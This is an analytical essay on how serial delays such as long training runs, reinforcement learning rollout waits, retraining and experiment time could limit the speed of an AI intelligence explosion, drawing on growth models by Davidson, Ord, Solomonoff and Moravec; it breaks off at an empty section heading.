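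A shortage of text could instead make the shortest possible training run longer. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained small models on the same text many times, as developers may have to do once they run out of new text. Small batches work best in this setting, probably because their noisier gradients make it harder for the model to memorise the text. A model with 1.5 billion weights did best with batches of about 260,000 tokens, an eighth of the smallest size that developers typically use for such models. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion different tokens, could need more than 20 years of sequential training to get close to its best result.

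This is the most striking estimate of a serial limit on training, but it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest model Min trained was nearly 50 times smaller than the one in the 20-year case, and none was trained on more than 20 different tokens per weight, compared with more than 140 in that case. The 20 years is also the time needed to learn nearly everything possible from the data. Min found that developers with a deadline should use larger batches and accept a somewhat higher loss.

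### Waiting for whole attempts

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and a scoring system rates the results. Training then updates the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt can involve writing thousands of tokens in sequence and running tools, so the time between updates may be far longer than a few seconds.

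Suppose each attempt takes two hours, and each update waits for a full batch of attempts by the latest version of the model. A thousand updates then take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. Shorter communication delays between chips would hardly reduce that time.

The slowest attempts cause much of the wait. *Seer* (2025) found that only the longest attempts were still running for nearly 50% of a batch's time, which left many chips underused. *Part II* (2025), which describes the training system ROLL Flash, reports that extra chips barely help. They can run more attempts at once, but each attempt still has to finish its own chain of steps.

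Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by having some chips keep generating attempts while others update the model. An attempt may therefore come from a version of the model that is several updates old by the time it is used for training. If attempts are allowed to lag by *k* updates, then *k* + 1 updates can happen in the time that one attempt takes. The table applies this to the thousand updates with two-hour attempts, ignoring the time for the updates themselves.

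| Greatest lag allowed | Time between updates | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 83 days |
| 1 update | 1 hour | 42 days |
| 3 updates | 30 minutes | 21 days |
| 11 updates | 10 minutes | 7 days |

If batches stay the same size, a lag of 11 also means running 12 times as many attempts at once, so the developer is again using more chips to save time. But the model learns less sequentially, because a new attempt can't benefit from attempts still under way when it starts.

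*Laminar* (2025) reports that many systems allow a lag of only one update, and that this isn't enough to hide the wait for the longest attempts. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that longer lags can destabilise training unless developers correct for them, because the model learns from decisions that its current version might not make.

Attempts at hard problems tend to take longer, so they are more likely to be out of date when they finish. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that a strict age limit on attempts may therefore discard them disproportionately, which would be a serious drawback for a company training AI to do long research tasks. The paper proposes counting all the ageing that happens while a finished attempt waits to be used, but discounting the ageing that happens during the attempt when the model's behaviour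 has changed little.

Another system, *DORA* (2026), keeps several versions of the model running at once. This lets a long attempt finish with the version that started it, unless that version exceeds an age limit.

Reports differ on whether overlapping makes the final model worse. *Part II* reports that it speeds up training without hurting performance, as long as each attempt is recent enough. But *Seer* reports that many developers still prefer to wait for every attempt because this makes training more stable. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, most large-scale reinforcement learning for language models still involved waiting for every attempt as of July 2026.

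These waits are a more plausible serial limit than the latency wall, and they grow with the length of the task. With day-long attempts, a thousand updates would take 1,000 days without overlap and 83 days with a lag of 11 updates. Models that generate text faster would shorten the attempts, but wouldn't speed up the tools or experiments they use. Developers could also make fewer updates with more attempts in each, up to a critical batch size for this kind of training. Or they could train on shorter tasks and hope the skills carry over to longer ones.

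### Why training runs last months

Today's text-prediction training runs are long mostly by choice. Llama's estimated 6.2 seconds per update is about 1,700 times the 3.6-millisecond floor. Epoch AI reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took about two months on around 16,000 chips. More chips could have shortened the run, but Meta would have had to buy them or take them from other work.

Companies also have reasons to limit how long they train. In 2022 Epoch AI published a model of the longest run worth doing. In the model, a developer has a fixed budget and release date. Starting later leaves less time for training, but the same money buys better chips. If chips improve at a rate *g* per year, waiting is worthwhile until the remaining time is 1/*g* years. With *g* at about 0.28, no run should last longer than 42.6 months. Better algorithms are another reason to wait and reduce the limit to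 about 10 months. If budgets are also growing, it falls to 5.4 months.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares this model with data on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which is above the lowest of the limits but well below the others. But the model's account of how developers make decisions fit the evidence poorly. On average, they used chips that were two and a half years old, and several researchers said they didn't plan runs this way. New chips also arrive every year or two rather than continuously, so a delay of a few weeks usually gains nothing. Because a company can keep using its chips after a run ends, buying them late wastes less money than the model assumes.

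The argument is a better guide to incentives than a prediction, and it sets a maximum length for a run, not a minimum. Faster progress would lower that maximum. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while chips improved at the old rate and budgets stayed fixed, the longest worthwhile run would fall from 10 months to about 38 days. In that time, a run of 250,000 updates could still spend 13 seconds on each, twice the estimate for Llama. A thousand rounds of reinforcement learning would have 55 minutes each, so if attempts took two hours, the developer would have to accept a lag of at least two updates.

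## Retraining and experiments as delays in the loop

An AI system doesn't become smarter by discovering a better training algorithm. Its developer has to train a successor with the algorithm and test the result before the discovery produces better researchers. A common objection to a fast takeoff is that this wait would remain even if a company had millions of AI researchers. If every new system took three months to train, a company could produce at most four successive generations per year.

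Four generations a year could still bring very fast progress if each were a huge improvement on the last. Researchers can also keep looking for better algorithms during a training run. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how short training runs can become and how much a company can improve its AI without a new run.

### Five doublings become six

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he called a rough research note, tried to estimate the delay from retraining. He began with a standard growth model in which software progress accelerates (*r* is above 1) once AI does all the research. His median estimate was that software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

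He then divided AI development into two steps, improving the software and retraining the AI. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company has to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of software produce AI researchers good enough to halve the time needed to improve the software further. The company uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half as much computation, which halves the length of the training run. The sixth doubling doesn't make the AI smarter, so the pace doubles after every six doublings of software instead of five.

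The table shows how much time this adds if the first doubling takes a month and the acceleration continues without limit.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | Whole series without retraining | Whole series with retraining | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, rising to 2 | 2.0 months | 3.4 months | 71% |
| 5, rising to 6 | 7.7 months | 9.2 months | 19% |
| 20, rising to 21 | 29.4 months | 30.8 months | 5% |

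The last row corresponds to the median settings of Davidson and Houlden's later simulation, in which progress accelerates very gradually. Retraining makes the biggest difference to the most explosive scenarios, but in this analysis it never stops progress from accelerating.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that includes a delay, τ, between an improvement and its return as better research. In this model, *R* compares how much a small improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If *R* is above 1, the effects of the improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, whatever the delay. But the delay limits how fast they grow. Even with unlimited research, the growth rate can't exceed

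ln(*R*) / τ

With *R* = 2 and a delay of three months, the effects can at best double every three months. Adding researchers doesn't raise this limit, but shortening the delay to one month would let the effects double as often as every month.

Davidson's result depends on the assumption that developers keep shortening their training runs as progress speeds up. He warns that if they can't make training parallel enough, retraining could slow an explosion much more. The assumption looks safe for text prediction, because the physical minimum training time is far below the length of today's runs. It is much less safe for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where each update may have to wait hours or days for the model to finish its attempts.

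Suppose a company spends nine months improving its software and then three months retraining. If retraining always takes three months, the cycle can't become more than four times faster. If two of those months can be eliminated but the third is unavoidable waiting, the limit is twelve times. Davidson also treats the two steps as strictly sequential. In practice they overlap, so his estimate of the delay is too high.

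### Sixteen months instead of five

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models that both begin when a company has just trained an AI that can do all AI research. The training run used 10²⁹ FLOP and took 100 days. Algorithmic efficiency then doubles about once a month, roughly ten times faster than in early 2025.

In one spreadsheet, every improvement makes the AI researchers more productive immediately. In the other, the company uses half of its training chips to find better algorithms and half to continue training the AI. New training counts for more as algorithms improve, but at first it adds little to the 100 days of training the AI has already had. The effective amount of training has grown by only 60% after 60 days, but after 200 days it is 13 times the original amount.

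With one set of parameters, software reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it, though real software would reach some limit earlier. If the initial training run takes 30 days instead of 100, the time with retraining falls to 10 months.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day initial run | 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
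| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | not given | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concluded that an explosion would probably take at least ten months, unless training runs had become much shorter before it began or companies could improve their AI a lot without retraining.

The spreadsheets may exaggerate the delay, because the version with retraining takes half of the training chips away from research. Some of the slowdown may therefore come from having fewer chips for research and not from waiting. They may also understate the delay, because that version lets the company keep adding to the same model, and training every generation from scratch would probably take longer. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil built a version with training from scratch, but gives no results from it.

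Retraining triples the length of the explosion in the spreadsheets but adds only about 20% in the simple analysis, mainly because the two make different assumptions about training runs before the explosion. In the simple analysis, runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so a three-month run has shrunk to about nine days by the time software is improving ten times faster. In the spreadsheets, progress is already ten times faster at the start, but a run still takes 100 days. The spreadsheets are therefore a better guide if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have adapted.

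Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expected the growth to stop around 2027, when runs would last about nine months. If that trend holds, an intelligence explosion would begin with long runs, as in the spreadsheets.

However, developers could probably shorten their runs quickly. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The run in Davidson's spreadsheets is a thousand times larger, so the length of future runs depends heavily on how much computation training the first fully automated researchers takes.

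### Ways to avoid the wait

Companies can improve a finished model by training it further or giving it better tools. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) write that developers could make and test some of these improvements in a day. They cite an estimate that selected improvements raised performance by as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. If software efficiency doubled every month, a gain of that size would equal two to five months of progress, about as long as a typical training run.

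Kaplan's data show how much a model can improve after it has learned to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 was better at prediction. Radar Digital cautions that the scores came from different test configurations. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, which can itself take a long time. Davidson and colleagues expect such improvements to bring diminishing returns, after which the time needed to train new models would limit progress.

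Improvements in inference efficiency, which make a trained model cheaper or faster to run, can take effect immediately. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, partly because of better hardware. But some savings come from training a smaller model to match an older one, which requires another training run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also found that research effort brought lower returns in efficiency than in capability in 80% of simulations. A company that relied on efficiency while waiting for its next model would therefore probably be using the weaker source of growth.

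Companies can also use better training algorithms to shorten runs, as in Davidson's sixth doubling. Cutting a 100-day run to 30 days takes about 1.7 doublings of efficiency, or less than two months of progress at one doubling a month. In the spreadsheet where the pace doubles after three doublings, starting with the shorter run saves six months. Companies that expected an explosion would therefore have good reason to shorten their runs in advance. They could keep shortening them until most of the remaining time was taken up by steps that had to happen in order.

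Developers can also test ideas on small models and predict how well those ideas will work in large ones. On the same chips, a test with 1% of the computation of a three-month run takes about a day. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that further research could improve these predictions. But small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in much larger models, and a company that relied on a wrong prediction could waste a whole training run.

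### Experiments as serial steps

Research also requires waiting for experiments. AI agents write code and analyse results quickly, so these waits already take up much of their time. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) tracked how agents spent their time training models to improve on five benchmarks. Waiting for training runs, submitting results and having them graded took between 35% and 95% of that time. By Amdahl's law, an agent that did everything else instantly would finish nearly three times as fast if these steps took 35% of the time, but only about 5% faster if they took 95%.

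*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that carried out projects and wrote papers about them. The projects lasted an average of 4 to 13 hours, depending on the agent, and the experimental stage took 67% to 83% of the time. The agents spent part of that stage fixing problems with the experiments, so faster agents could shorten it.

The length of a project is a poor measure of its serial depth, because elapsed time can include a lot of avoidable delay. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a programme that ran roughly 150 computing jobs over about ten weeks. The median run took about two and a half hours. If all the jobs had taken that long, the agent could have run them one after another in about 16 days.

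More agents can run more experiments at once. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), one agent completed 2.26 trials per hour and a team of ten completed 18.15, about eight times as many. Each trial had a budget of ten minutes, so results came back soon enough to influence later proposals. If each trial took a month, ten agents could still complete many more trials than one, but they would have only about twelve chances a year to use results in choosing what to try next.

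A company can sometimes speed up this learning without extra chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, note that companies divide their chips among several projects partly because each team spends a lot of time writing code. If AI wrote the code almost instantly, a company could give all its chips to one project at a time. Suppose five experiments each take five weeks on a fifth of the chips. Running them together produces all five results after five weeks. Running them one after another on all the chips would produce a result every week, and each result could improve the next experiment. This works only while adding chips makes an experiment proportionally faster.

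### Choosing better experiments

*Pseudocode for the model* describes Eli Lifland's early 2024 simulation, which treats research as a series of experiments. The simulation has a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own times for design, programming, running and analysis. Each experiment improves the efficiency of AI algorithms by a different amount.

As AI improves, it speeds up every stage except running the experiment. Better monitoring can still shorten a run, for example by stopping an experiment once the answer is clear. The simulation has ten research teams, each able to run up to three experiments at once. If every experiment ran for two weeks, the teams could complete at most 30 in that time, however fast they did the other stages.

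The simulation gives each team a level of research taste, *T*. To choose an experiment, the team draws *T* candidates at random and picks the one with the largest gain per unit of researcher time. A team with more taste therefore makes more progress with the same number of experiments.

To see the effect in a simpler case, suppose one experiment in ten makes training 10% more efficient, the rest achieve nothing, and a team always recognises a good experiment among its candidates. Doubling efficiency takes a little over seven successes. The table shows the average time to double efficiency if experiments run one after another and each lasts two weeks.

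| Candidates considered (*T*) | Chance of success | Experiments needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 73 | 2.8 years |
| 3 | 27% | 27 | 1 year |
| 10 | 65% | 11 | 22 weeks |
| 50 | 99% | 7 | 15 weeks |

Choosing better experiments cuts the total time by a factor of ten without shortening any experiment. Beyond that point, better choices no longer help because nearly every experiment already succeeds. In Lifland's simulation, some experiments produce larger gains than others, so a team that was better at choosing them could keep finding larger gains until it ran short of good experiments.

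Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this approach promising but didn't explore it in detail. The approach explains how taste could save time but provides no evidence of how much. To estimate the amount, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company whose staff were all as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times faster than one whose staff were all average. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

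Measured gains are much smaller so far. *PrimeScientist* (2026) tested a system that decides how to allocate effort among lines of research. The system cut the average search time from 42 minutes to 32, but the median stayed at 34. With only twelve searches per method, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the system mainly shortened the slowest searches.

Some estimates multiply several improvements. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how AI that chose experiments ten times better, learned five times more from each and avoided wasteful bugs might, in principle, help make progress 2,500 times faster. But multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. When Kokotajlo and Lifland combined their estimates of separate gains from superhuman AI researchers, they got a 417-fold speedup. They thought this was too high and used 25-fold instead, based mainly on surveys.

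### Software, chip design and chip production

Davidson and colleagues compare the software feedback loop with two others. In one, AI could design better chips, which would make AI more capable. In the other, AI and robots could build more chip factories. The table gives the main delays in each loop, along with Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates of how likely each is to accelerate without help from the others, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

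| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make enough new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% |

The software loop has the shortest delay, but it is also the least likely to keep accelerating. If software progress stalled, chips could still drive an explosion, but it would start much more slowly. A factory can begin making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year.

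They argue that the slowest part of a loop needn't set its pace. AI would first improve whatever had the shortest delays, and the resulting progress could help shorten the longer ones. Some slow activities also contribute little. Basic materials science, for example, can take a long time to affect chips, but chip design and better manufacturing equipment drive more of the progress. This second argument is weaker for training runs, because new models are a major source of software progress.

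Davidson and colleagues suggest that, as a theoretical limit, effective compute might eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times faster than in recent years. Improvements to finished models could sustain this pace at first, but once those ran out, training would have to become far shorter. They think a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, partly because training takes months.

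### Contact with the real world

AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack experience of other work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that broad superintelligence needs "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". Models become good at what they practise, and AI companies have little data that would let them practise running a company or designing drones for a war. The internet contains plenty of advice about such tasks but few records of people doing them step by step.

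Reed doubts that better algorithms or simulations could solve this problem. Even an algorithm that learns from very few examples needs some. A simulation can teach a skill only if its designers can tell whether the AI is succeeding, and for many tasks success depends on how customers, voters or opponents react. Reed notes that even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on one popular benchmark.

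Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that people who argue as Reed does confuse a trained model with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, can learn both games. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people use it to study physics. AI researchers could therefore develop a very efficient learning algorithm using digital tasks, then apply it to other work.

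On this view, the necessary experience could be collected quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, an AI could learn from about 300 years of experience. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion, although some companies might refuse to share their data.

This addresses the shortage of data well, but slow feedback less well. A thousand four-month recordings don't show how a two-year project turned out if nobody recorded its later stages. Older records could fill some of these gaps, but they can't show the results of a strategy that nobody has tried. Biology has similar delays. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) observes that automated laboratories can handle samples faster but can't make cells grow faster than their natural limits allow.

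Reed's argument also allows for a fast takeoff in AI research itself, because companies can observe that work directly and test ideas on their own computers. Forethought identifies two data problems that would still slow it. Models learned existing techniques from a mass of human explanations and code, which new techniques would lack, and AI would have to produce training data better than anything humans had made. Forethought expects the takeoff to last less than twice as long as it would without these problems.

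It also argues that they would not stop progress from accelerating, because they would make every stage harder by a similar proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, a series of steps that would have taken eight months takes twelve. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a fixed wait. If every step includes an extra month that never gets shorter, that month eventually takes up most of each step.

### Evidence on time-intensive processes

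In their September 2026 review of the evidence for an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues treat time-intensive processes as one of four kinds of friction that could slow it. They conclude that there is a lack of direct evidence about how much these processes could hold back progress. They consider training runs the most significant case. They say that improving models after training and making training more efficient might reduce the problem, but that it is unclear how far these methods can go.

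The lack of evidence matters for their example, in which progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. By then software has doubled about nine times, and the ninth doubling takes two weeks. If no doubling could take less than three months, the same nine doublings would take 29 months. The three-month minimum is a pessimistic assumption, because one training run can include several doublings and some improvements don't need a run.

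Chan and colleagues still think the evidence is consistent with a software-driven explosion. They want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report how much training runs and experiments slow their progress. A particularly useful measure would be the time between discovering an improvement and first using it in a system that does research. If that time were falling as fast as progress was speeding up, Davidson's simple analysis would be a good guide. If it stayed at several months, the longer delays in his spreadsheets would be more realistic.

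## Generation time and the limits of runaway growth

The delay between discovering an improvement and using it affects the shape of AI progress as well as its pace. The standard growth equation omits this delay because it counts better software as extra researchers as soon as the software exists. For some parameter values, the equation then predicts that AI ability will become infinite on a particular date.

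### Growth that reaches infinity

Let *A* be the ability of AI systems and *k* a constant that sets the pace. A simple equation for progress that feeds on itself is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

If *p* is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the whole infinite series of doublings fits into a finite time:

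time to infinity = 1 / (*k*(*p* − 1)*A*₀^(*p*−1))

Here *A*₀ is the ability at the start. If *A*₀ is 1, *k* is 1 per year and *p* is 2, ability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half. It passes 1,000 about nine hours before the end of the year, when it becomes infinite. If *p* is 1.1 instead, ability becomes infinite at the end of the tenth year. In the standard takeoff model *p* is 1 + λ − β, so ability becomes infinite in a finite time whenever λ is larger than β.

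Mathematicians call the point at which a quantity becomes infinite a singularity. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, therefore calls growth that reaches such a point "singular growth" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives the example

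d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + log *x*)

Starting from 1, *x* is about 6 at time 1, 600 at time 2 and 200 million at time 3, but it stays finite at every later time. If the logarithm is squared, *x* becomes infinite at time 1.57.

Ord gives a general test for whether growth is singular. Each small gain in ability takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by the speed of progress at that level. Growth is singular only if these times, summed from the starting ability up to infinity, add up to a finite total. In Moravec's first example, the total is just barely infinite.

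One argument for expecting growth of that borderline kind draws on how networks gain value. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's reasoning that doubling a network's users doubles the number of people served, but the value to each person rises only with the logarithm of the network's size. Ord suggests that AI researchers might benefit from each other in the same way. In a continuous model, though, this is a narrow range of cases, and a little duplicated work or a slight rise in the difficulty of finding ideas would move growth outside that range.

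### A singularity that came due

Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", only one of which involves infinite progress. Sandberg and Ord both knew of few people, if any, who considered infinite progress plausible. Economists usually choose equations that rule it out from the start, but Sandberg and Ord think an equation with a singularity can be useful before it breaks down. The equations of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists treat as signs that the theory no longer applies.

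World population provides a test of a singular model, because the model's predicted date has now passed. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to historical estimates and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years.

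Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. Had it stayed on the curve, it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). People can't reproduce that fast. The essay *1960* argues that even in ideal conditions, population could at most double each generation. That limit is too strict, since families can be large, but doubling every five years would mean a 32-fold increase in a 25-year generation, which would require about 64 surviving children per woman.

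Human population growth stopped following the hyperbolic curve before it reached any such limit. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at around 2052 but found that the growth rate had peaked in 1970, some 80 years earlier. One explanation that Sandberg cites is that parents began to have fewer children and invest more in each. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) still finds that a singular curve reaching infinity in 2030 fits the data from 1700 to 2000. So a singular model can fit three centuries of data and then fail because of a factor it leaves out.

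Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, points out that von Foerster expected, in the 1960 paper, that social, biological or ecological limits would keep population within bounds.

### Replacing continuous growth with loops

In the continuous equation, each improvement immediately starts to help with the next, but any real feedback loop takes time. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes them well enough, but a step in AI development can last months.

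Ord therefore counts loops. Let *A*ₙ be the ability of AI after *n* loops. Each loop adds an amount that depends on the ability already reached:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

The *n*th loop takes a time *T*ₙ, which Ord calls the generation time. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold.

1. The durations *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in ability from all the loops add up to infinity.

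If the durations of the loops add up to infinity, only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, ability can never exceed the starting level plus that total. But if the durations have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many loops finish before some date. A finite number of those loops is enough to pass any given level of ability, so AI passes every level before that date.

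Singular growth requires both conditions. If every loop takes at least some minimum time, the durations add up to infinity and singular growth is impossible, however much each loop achieves. Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, which is a narrow case in continuous models, is the normal result once loops take time.

Two of Ord's examples show that the distinction has little to do with speed. In the first, the loops take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth loop, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the loop durations add up to infinity, so there is no singularity.

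In the second example, the *n*th loop takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n* to ability. This growth is singular and reaches infinity after about 101 years, but after 90 years ability has risen by only about 225. The first example is far more worrying for anyone concerned about fast takeoff.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The classic model of shrinking loops comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. These systems then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed doubles without limit, but the doubling times add up to only four years, so both conditions hold and the singularity arrives at the end of year 4.

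The model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, uses continuous equations and also includes money. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, with AI included and the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, *R* the rate of spending on AI and *a* a constant. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *ac*

The first equation describes how spending enlarges the community, and the second describes how a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff chose *a* so that human researchers alone would double *x* every four years. *R* = 1 means spending enough to buy, at the initial price, the equivalent of the whole human community in a year.

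| Spending (*R*) | Time to infinity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 years |
| 0.1 | 11.1 years |
| 0.01 | 21.5 years |

A hundredfold cut in spending delays the predicted infinity less than fivefold, because the price of computing falls ever faster. Solomonoff didn't expect a literal infinity and wrote that such results usually mean the equations are ceasing to be valid. But in the middle case, a community at least a hundred times as productive seemed very likely within the 11 years. Solomonoff compared this to getting relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in one year.

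Each cycle of the hardware loop takes at least as long as manufacturing the faster computers. In the simplified version, the fifth doubling takes six weeks. If replacing the world's AI chips takes about a year, as current estimates suggest, the sequence fails well before the fifth doubling unless AI also makes factories much faster.

Whether growth runs away depends on how quickly the loops shrink. Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) models a loop in which computing power helps to produce knowledge, and knowledge increases computing power. Growth is only exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but it reaches a singularity if computing power grows with the square of knowledge. Moravec was surprised that the boundary between these outcomes lay between two such tame assumptions.

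Ord restates the boundary in terms of generations. Suppose the first loop takes 100 days. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n* times as fast as the first, the loops take 100, 50, 33 and 25 days and so on, and the total is infinite. If it is *n*² times as fast, they take 100, 25, 11 and 6 days and so on, and infinitely many loops fit into 164 days. Moravec's threshold lies just above the first case. The speed-up has to grow faster than

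*n* × log *n* × log(log *n*) × …

with as many further logarithms as one cares to add.

No real measurement could distinguish growth just above this line from growth just below it, and the difference would hardly matter. The *n*-fold speed-up is not singular, but it still fits 21 loops into the first year and about four quadrillion into the first ten years, by which time each loop would take two nanoseconds. Physical limits would stop loops from shrinking long before it mattered whether their total duration was finite.

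### A floor on the loop

Suppose each loop doubles AI's ability, the first takes 100 days, and each later loop takes half as long as the last, down to a minimum of 10 days. The first four loops take 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 days, ending on day 187.5. Another 17 loops of 10 days each fit into the rest of the year.

| Shortest possible loop | Doublings in the first year | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
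| 100 days (no shortening) | 3 | 8 times |
| 30 days | 9 | 512 times |
| 10 days | 21 | 2 million times |
| 1 day | 173 | 10⁵² times |
| No minimum | Unlimited by day 200 | Infinite |

Every row except the last avoids a singularity, but the pace of progress varies widely among them. A 100-day minimum would hold progress to a pace that companies and governments might be able to follow. With a 10-day minimum, AI would improve a millionfold within the year. Without any minimum, it would reach that level just before day 200, about five months sooner. With a one-day minimum, something else would probably stop progress first, since the calculated gain of 10⁵² is far beyond any plausible limit on software.

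Ord makes a similar point about a steady speed-up. If AI made research ten times faster without accelerating it further, each year would bring a decade of progress. Safety research and regulation might not keep up, even though the growth curve would have the same shape as before.

A minimum loop time also doesn't set a minimum doubling time, because one loop can contain several doublings. Suppose every loop takes three months, but the first makes AI 2 times better, the second 4 times, the third 16 times and the fourth 256 times. The average doubling time falls from three months to 11 days without any loop getting shorter, and after a year AI is 32,768 times better. To show that takeoff speed is limited, a critic has to argue both that each loop has a minimum duration and that the improvement from one loop is limited.

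### Phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero and finds it plausible that each loop would improve AI by a similar percentage. On those assumptions, an intelligence explosion would have four phases.

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall towards machine speeds. Growth is faster than exponential because the growth rate itself keeps rising.
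3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, growth slows down, and the curve levels off.

In the example with a 10-day minimum, the second phase lasts until day 187.5. With one doubling every 10 days after that, AI would reach a millionfold improvement, the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the limit on software quality, before the end of the first year. It would reach the upper end after about 22 months if progress didn't slow down. The third phase could therefore be short, but most of the total gain would come from it rather than the more dramatic second phase.

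The ceiling could be well below the greatest possible intelligence. Ord notes that progress could stop at the limits of what neural networks or silicon chips can do, or earlier if the first systems lack the data or ability to continue.

The weakest part of this account is the assumption that every loop yields the same percentage gain. In the standard growth equation, the percentage gain from a loop of fixed length is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the first loop doubles ability, each loop would triple ability once AI is a thousand times better. Growth would still be faster than exponential in the third phase.

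That calculation holds only if every additional AI researcher can find useful work within the loop. If Trammell's ceiling on parallel research kept the useful workforce at its original size, the gain per loop would be proportional to *A*^(−β). At the same thousandfold level, each loop would add only about 3%. So once loops can't get any shorter, the pace depends on how much parallel work a laboratory can fit into each one.

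### Overlapping generations

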